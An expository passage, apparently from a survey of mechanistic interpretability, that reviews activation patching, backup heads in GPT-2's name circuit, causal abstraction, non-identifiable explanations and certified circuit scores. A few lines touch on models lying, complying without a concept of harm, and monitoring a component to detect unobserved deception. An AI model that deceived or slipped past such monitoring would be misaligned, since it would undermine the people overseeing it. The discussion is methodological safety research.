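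Groups of heads also interact. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with values from the corrupted sentences, the score difference fell by 4.75 points. When they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68, because of the other 118 heads. Corrupting those heads lowers the score difference by 1.44 points if the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 points if the circuit is already corrupted. They favour the right name in the first case and the wrong one in the second, so any measure of their contribution has to specify the state of the circuit.

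Changing one head at a time cannot reveal whether the effect of head A depends on head B. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) recommends running the interventions that single-component patching leaves out. To test for this dependence, a researcher needs four outputs: with neither head changed, only A changed, only B changed, and both changed. That is easy for one pair, but 144 heads make 10,296 pairs, and there are far more groups of three or more.

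### What the backup heads do

In the toy circuit where either head was enough, the interaction was negative because B could replace A. But a negative interaction does not by itself show redundancy. The four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers all have negative interactions. If they are substitutes, corrupting them should do more damage once the Name Movers are gone, but for three of the four it made almost no difference.

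| Backup head | Interaction with the rest of the model | Total indirect effect | Change in that effect once the Name Movers are corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 (resembles Name Movers) | −0.368 | 0.113 | −0.015 |
| L10H1 (resembles Name Movers) | −0.146 | 0.110 | +0.017 |
| L9H0 (resembles Name Movers) | −0.100 | −0.024 | +0.009 |
| L10H6 (resembles Name Movers) | −0.132 | 0.177 | +0.097 |
| L10H2 | −0.074 | 0.052 | +0.260 |
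| L11H9 | +0.015 | 0.045 | +0.066 |
| L9H7 | +0.181 | 0.336 | +0.028 |
| L11H2 | +0.002 | −0.359 | +0.596 |

L11H2 changes the most, from harming performance to helping it, yet its interaction with the rest of the model is almost zero. So a head may act as a backup even when its interaction is near zero, and a negative interaction does not prove that a head is redundant.

A head can have a negative interaction even when no other head can replace it. Suppose head A adds 1 to the score for Mary, and on the clean input another head, C, subtracts 90% of whatever A adds. Restoring A in the corrupted run raises the score by 1, but corrupting A in the clean run lowers it by only 0.1, because C's subtraction disappears too. The interaction is therefore −0.9. The Negative Name Movers may have a similar effect on L9H9.

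Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation in general occurs because removing a component releases an opposing force that was already there, not because a spare part switches on. To test this, they changed a component's value gradually instead of removing it. The response of a part that switches on only when needed should stay flat and then jump, whereas opposition that is always present should produce a straight line. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false. Of 81 units downstream of the component they changed, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed its signal. Straight lines fitted to three settings predicted the response at intermediate settings well. In the GPT-2 name circuit, the responses of seven of the ten heads they could test fitted a straight line, and all seven heads opposed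 the signal.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, interpret the name circuit differently, describing the backups as dormant until the Name Movers fail. When they removed the three Name Movers, the score difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the Name Movers again but held the backups at their values from the intact model, the score difference fell by a further 0.57. The backups as a group therefore make up for some of the loss. This is compatible with the table above, where two of the eight heads account for most of the change.

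The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups respond gradually as more Name Movers are removed, and backups that contribute 0.57 in the intact model are not dormant. Ahmad and colleagues' straight lines count against a sudden switch, but a head that gradually takes over a job would produce a similar line. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both processes in another model, Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten heads one by one, the backups' contribution rose and the opposition nearly disappeared.

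Gong and colleagues do show that testing components one at a time in the intact model could not distinguish a truly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They recommend removing the main heads first and ranking the others by how much their effects grow. In the name circuit, this ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. Holding the top eight heads in their ranking at their usual values also caused a larger loss than doing the same to the eight on Wang's list, 0.90 points compared with 0.57.

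The method requires a researcher to know which heads to remove first. When Gong and colleagues tried other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the ranking was no better than chance at identifying the backup heads.

### When interactions are negligible

Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved a limit on the size of the interaction between a component and the rest of the model. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output when the input changes from corrupted to clean, and δ_B the change in everything that reaches later layers by other routes. Then

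|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × C,

where ‖ ‖ stands for the size of a change and C is the greatest curvature of the later calculation over the range between the runs. The interaction is zero if the component does not respond to the change of input, if nothing else does, or if the later layers simply add the two changes' effects.

Suppose the output is M × B, and M and B are both 1 on the corrupted input. If both are 2 on the clean input, the pure indirect effect is 1 and the interaction is also 1. If both are only 1.1 on the clean input, the pure indirect effect is 0.1 and the interaction is 0.01. Reducing the differences in M and B tenfold therefore reduces the pure indirect effect tenfold and the interaction a hundredfold.

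This helps explain why Vig and colleagues found that, for attention heads, the direct and indirect effects approximately added up to the total effect. The effects can add up this way only if the pure and total indirect effects are about equal, and the sentences in this test differed only in one pronoun, "she" or "he".

Interactions are also rare in some of the networks that researchers use to check their methods. These are small transformers that software builds from a known program, so researchers know the right answer. In 99 of the 129 that Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined, the interaction was practically zero for every component and input pair they tested. A method that works on these networks may therefore fail on a language model that learned from text.

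Very similar inputs make the two tests agree, but they can also hide components. When the two names are swapped, the repeated name stays in the same position. Wang and colleagues had found that the Duplicate Token and Induction heads mainly signal that position, so their outputs barely change. With these inputs, the corrupting test leaves all four Induction heads out of the top 26. It ranks one of them, L5H5, second when the corrupted sentence has three new names.

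## What component tests can establish

If corrupting head L5H5 in GPT-2 Small reduces the score difference, the experiment supports the claim that the head affects the prediction. It takes more evidence to show that the head is necessary for the prediction, that it belongs to "the" circuit, or that it represents the position of the repeated name.

### Five claims about a component

Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's three levels to sort claims of this kind. They treat uniqueness and how to name a concept as further problems that can remain even when the evidence is at the right level.

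| Claim | Evidence it needs, according to Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The component's value predicts the output | Recorded values and outputs |
| Changing the component changes the output on average | An intervention, over a stated set of inputs |
| The component was necessary on this input | A structural model that specifies what stays fixed when the component changes |
| This is the only mechanism | Evidence that rules out the alternatives |
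| The component represents a given concept | Examples in which the concept varies separately from whatever usually accompanies it, and interventions showing that the model uses the component |

Being able to predict a property from a model's internal values is weak evidence that the model uses that property, as Joshi and colleagues illustrate with an early language model called BERT. A simple classifier can read a word's part of speech from BERT's internal values with more than 97 per cent accuracy. But when other researchers removed the information that such classifiers rely on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before, so it seemed to make little use of that information.

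A researcher can also misname the concept that an internal value represents, because two concepts may vary together in her examples. Suppose a value is high when a model answers honestly and low when it lies. If the honest answers are also more formal, the value may track formality. She needs casual honest answers and formal lies to separate the two. Even if adding to the value makes the model more honest, that does not establish that the value represents honesty, because the change may work through a route that the model does not normally use, as in the three-unit network.

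### An audit of published claims

Joshi and colleagues also checked how often researchers' wording goes beyond their evidence. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models and assigned a level to each claim's method and a level to its wording. Reading a concept from internal values counts as association, the first level, and activation patching counts as intervention, the second. For wording, "predicts" is at the first level, "mediates" is at the second, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" are at the third.

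Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5 per cent had wording that could be read as stronger than the method allows (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 44 to 63). Most of these were one level too high, typically because researchers had used patching and then described "the circuit". Another 12.4 per cent of all claims were two levels too high. The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain the problem.

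The audit's method is fairly weak. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, did the original coding with some human oversight. Seven models, including Opus 4.5 again, then classified the same claims. On an agreement scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.66 for the level of the method but 0.56 for the level of the wording, below Joshi and colleagues' threshold of 0.6. All seven agreed on the level of the wording for only a third of the claims. The share of claims classified as going beyond the evidence ranged from 34 to 66 per cent across the models, and was 42 per cent for Opus 4.5 with a fixed prompt.

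Much of the disagreement is probably about what words mean. "The circuit" may mean the only circuit, or just the one the researchers found. If claims that are too strong only because of such conventions count as acceptable, the figure falls to 47 per cent. Joshi and colleagues' coding rules also treat "may encode" like "encodes". The rules put "encodes" at the highest level, but the checklist the team offers to other researchers lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. The team says the audit measures how readers could misunderstand the papers, not whether the findings are wrong, and it cannot support a stronger conclusion.

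### Necessity on a single input

Joshi and colleagues say that patching cannot establish necessity, because necessity is a counterfactual claim. Computing a counterfactual takes three steps, and they say standard patching performs only the second, which makes the change.

This is right about patients, whose disturbances nobody can observe. But a neural network has no disturbances once the input is given, so there is nothing to infer in the first step, and the third step consists of letting the calculation run. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher reruns the same words with layer 5's values copied from a run on "The Colosseum is in", and the model now answers "Rome". She has observed both potential outcomes for the same unit. On this input, the model would not have answered "Paris" if layer 5 had held the other values, and no further evidence could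 change that conclusion. (If software picks the words at random, she also has to keep the random draws the same.)

Joshi and colleagues' statement seems too strong for a single input to a deterministic network, because the network's formulas are the structural model they ask for. They do, though, list when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers as a question for future research.

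The result of the rerun may, however, depend on which replacement value the researcher chooses, and an unnatural state could disrupt the behaviour by itself. If the behaviour survives, the component may still have helped to produce it, as in the case of Suzy's throw. The rerun also tests only a set of numbers, so a researcher must establish that those numbers are the model's concept of harm before saying that the model would have complied without that concept.

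Average effects give less information than reruns of individual inputs. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 inputs, and on 60 after a researcher removes a component. The removal may have made 20 right answers wrong, or it may have made 35 right answers wrong and 15 wrong answers right. The probability of necessity (PN) for right answers is 20/80 = 0.25 in the first case and 35/80 = 0.44 in the second. The researcher can tell the two cases apart by checking which answers changed.

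### Scores called necessity and sufficiency

Some researchers now report necessity and sufficiency as scores. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested a small image classifier that sorts pictures into ten classes, such as dog, deer and ship. Its components are 224 filters, which respond to visual patterns. For each class, the researchers selected the eight filters most closely associated with it.

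They tested necessity by setting the eight filters to zero for 100 correctly classified images per class. Accuracy fell from 100 to 61.7 per cent, a drop of 38.3 points, compared with 3.6 points for eight random filters. This average effect over images equals the probability of necessity (PN) for these images, with zero as the replacement value, because every image was classified correctly at the start and so no wrong answer could become right. The two figures could have differed if the test had included all the images. The filters were necessary for about 38 per cent of the correct answers, so calling them "necessary" without giving a number would be misleading.

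To test sufficiency, the researchers multiplied the eight filters' values by 30, 50 or 70 and checked whether the classifier switched from another class to the target class. It did so in 76.3 per cent of trials, compared with 6.7 per cent for random filters. The score resembles the probability of sufficiency (PS), which also concerns cases where the cause and the outcome are both absent, but the cause here is an extreme amplification. Testing whether the filters' ordinary response to a dog is enough to produce a dog classification would require copying in values from real pictures of dogs. The amplification test also does not show that the eight filters could cause the switch alone, since the other 216 were still running.

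Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, report similar scores for Mamba, a language model that reads text into a memory of fixed size instead of using attention. Their strongest circuits scored 0.72 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency. They tested necessity by zeroing a circuit's values and measuring the loss of performance, and sufficiency by copying its values from one input into another and measuring the change in the output. They give no formula with the scores, so 0.72 can't be assumed to be a probability. Copying values into a running model doesn't test a circuit in isolation, which would take a keep-only test, so the sufficiency scores don't establish their conclusion that no circuit is sufficient in isolation.

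Mohan and colleagues also call these circuits causally necessary for recalling facts, because removing them increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the right words, by 394 per cent. That figure matches their result for one of nine kinds of fact, the network that first broadcast a programme. Across the nine kinds, the increases ranged from 46 per cent for continents to 475 per cent for capital cities. These averages don't show how many individual facts the model could no longer recall.

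### Matching a network to an algorithm

Removing a component from a network can show that the component matters, but not what it computes. Atticus Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to study what components compute. Their work builds on definitions that Sander Beckers and Halpern published in 2019. Under this approach, a simple algorithm explains a network if matching interventions on the two give matching outputs.

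Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher suspects that it adds the first two before the third:

S = a + b

Y = S + c

She thinks that a component M holds S. To test this, she runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but copies in M's value from a run on (10, 20, 40). The same swap in the algorithm sets S to 30, so the output should be 30 + 3 = 33. Other hypotheses about M predict other outputs:

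| What M holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 33 |
| b + c | 61 |
| a | 15 |
| a + b + c | 70 |
| nothing that affects the output | 6 |

A single swap does not always show which sum M holds. If the second input had been (4, 5, 6), the output would be 12 whether M held a + b (9 + 3) or b + c (1 + 11). The researcher therefore tries many pairs of inputs and reports the proportion for which the network's output matches the algorithm's, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

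In the strictest version of causal abstraction, each variable in the algorithm must correspond to its own group of neurons. But networks often spread information over many neurons, so Geiger and colleagues proposed searching for new coordinates to describe a layer's values. The search adjusts a mapping from the values to the coordinates, usually a rotation, until swapping some of the coordinates has the effect that the algorithm predicts.

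This flexibility can give an algorithm perfect accuracy on a network that doesn't use it. Imagine a network whose hidden layer only copies a, b and c, and whose output adds all three in one step. We can describe the layer by a + b, a − b and c instead. On the input (1, 2, 3), these are 3, −1 and 3. If we replace the first with 30 and keep the others, then a = 14.5, b = 15.5 and c = 3, so the output is 33. An algorithm that adds a and b first gives the same output after this swap, and it matches the network on every other swap too. If we describe the layer by b + c, b − c and a, an algorithm that adds b and c first also matches on every swap. Both algorithms therefore have perfect accuracy, although the network computes neither a + b nor b + c as a separate step.

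We can fairly describe adding three numbers in one step as including both partial sums, but then a perfect score does not show the order of the steps, which the researcher wanted to know. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under corresponding interventions does not show where in the network each variable is.

### Many explanations of one network

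*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the explanations that fit neural networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its first network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

One study looked for circuits that compute XOR perfectly when everything else is deleted, and found 85. It then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. In a separate test, it started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under swaps. It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

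As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect match between algorithm and neurons, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations but did not remove the ambiguity.

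These counts exaggerate the practical difficulty somewhat. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from slight noise the researchers added, so it is easy to match. Two circuits also count separately if the only difference is an extra connection that has no effect. Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but that network is still far simpler than a language model. They reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why it would.

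They considered preferring the simplest explanation, but in their experiments simplicity did not single one out. They also asked whether it matters that more than one explanation fits, since physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities and make the same predictions. Nothing about the small network is hidden, so researchers can agree on every weight and on the result of every intervention, and still disagree about which simplified description of its circuit to give. In the case of the unmeasured gene, by contrast, the rival models gave different predictions about what would happen if people stopped smoking.

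### Mappings that fit almost any algorithm

Rotations are a restricted kind of mapping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without the restriction, and proved that any network can then be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the same task. Their main assumptions are that:

- different inputs always produce different values in every layer;
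- in every layer, some set of values would produce each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network performs the task correctly.

This is roughly because an unrestricted mapping can work like a look-up table. A layer's values identify the input, and the input determines what each variable in the algorithm should be. After a swap, the mapping can select whichever layer values lead to the output the algorithm requires. The match then reflects the mapping's complexity and is no evidence of how the network works.

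Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings on language models of different sizes, using the name-prediction task. Their algorithm first determines whether the names come in the order "A and B, A gave to" or "A and B, B gave to", and then picks the other name. With a complicated mapping, they matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models with random weights. They also matched it, less accurately, to fully trained small models that cannot do the task. They tested these matches on examples they had not used to fit the mapping, so simple memorisation does not explain the results.

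Sutter and colleagues describe the theorem as a proof of existence that relies on extreme overfitting, and it does not show that researchers can find every such mapping in practice. In another task, one of their three algorithms never did better than about 50 per cent with any mapping they tried. Rotations were more informative than complicated mappings. In a model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of a rotation rose as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

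One response is to allow only simple mappings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that which interventions count as evidence should depend on what we want from an explanation. It also notes that nobody had yet found a language model that stores a causal variable in a non-linear way, although researchers had found such storage in small networks. This makes rotations a reasonable starting point, but a researcher who uses only rotations would miss variables stored non-linearly, and those are the cases that would prove the restriction wrong.

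Simple mappings can also mislead, as the addition network shows. *Parasite Features* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, linear mappings can combine unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. A sensible precaution is to fit the same kind of mapping to a copy of the network with random weights. If the copy scores just as high, the trained network's score is not evidence of what it learned.

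### How certain a score is

Researchers usually calculate these scores from a sample of inputs, so chance also affects them. In 2024, Claudia Shi and colleagues proposed formal tests of whether a circuit preserves a model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses a more basic problem, which is that researchers often look at their results as they come in and stop when the score looks good. This makes ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic. If the number of tests is fixed in advance, 738 are enough to estimate the average of any score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05, with 95 per cent confidence. A researcher who wants to check repeatedly and stop early needs wider intervals that remain valid however often she looks. Asiaee provides such intervals, including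 a version that narrows faster when the scores vary little.

Asiaee applied them to parts of the name-prediction circuit in GPT-2 Small. The score for each pair of inputs was

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is the difference in score between the right and wrong names, and results below 0 or above 1 count as 0 or 1.

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Tests needed to show that it is at least 0.95 |
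|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 357 |

All five sets of heads pass, so the statistics can't establish which one is "the" circuit. Larger samples would make each estimate more precise but wouldn't rule out the alternatives. Asiaee acknowledges that the method addresses estimation, not identification. The same distinction applied to the hospital's records.

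The score also depends on which interventions the researcher chooses. In a classifier of handwritten digits, Asiaee replaced a layer of 512 units with simplified versions and checked how often the original and simplified networks agreed after swaps. The best version with 256 units agreed with the original 99 per cent of the time when each remaining unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 69 per cent of the time when the chance was 50 per cent. Readers need to know how the swaps were made to interpret either figure.

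### Whether usefulness is enough

Some researchers think these disputes about the true mechanism matter less than they seem. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and others argued in 2025 that interpretability researchers should judge their methods by results on tasks where success would mean progress towards a practical goal. Méloux and colleagues report that others answered Makelov's warning about unused routes in a similar way, arguing that an explanation is still useful if it lets people predict and control a model.

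Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if whatever produced it also works outside the test. Edits to the facts stored in a model sometimes fail when someone rephrases the question, and classifiers that read the model's internal values can fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should state the conditions under which their evidence is compatible with only one explanation, so they know what to check before relying on a method in a new setting.

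The reply is right about the weakness, but stating the conditions does not remove it. One method that Joshi and colleagues recommend can recover separate concepts, such as sentiment and topic, only if they vary separately in the data. Anyone who uses it in a new setting has to check that the recovered concepts still have the same effects there, much as they would have to retest a method chosen for its usefulness.

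The mechanism therefore matters more when nobody can test the method where people will use it. A company that wants to detect rude replies can collect thousands of them and measure how many its detector finds. It can't do this for a rare kind of deception that nobody has yet observed, so it needs some reason to believe that the component it monitors would be involved, and a high score on other tasks does not provide one.
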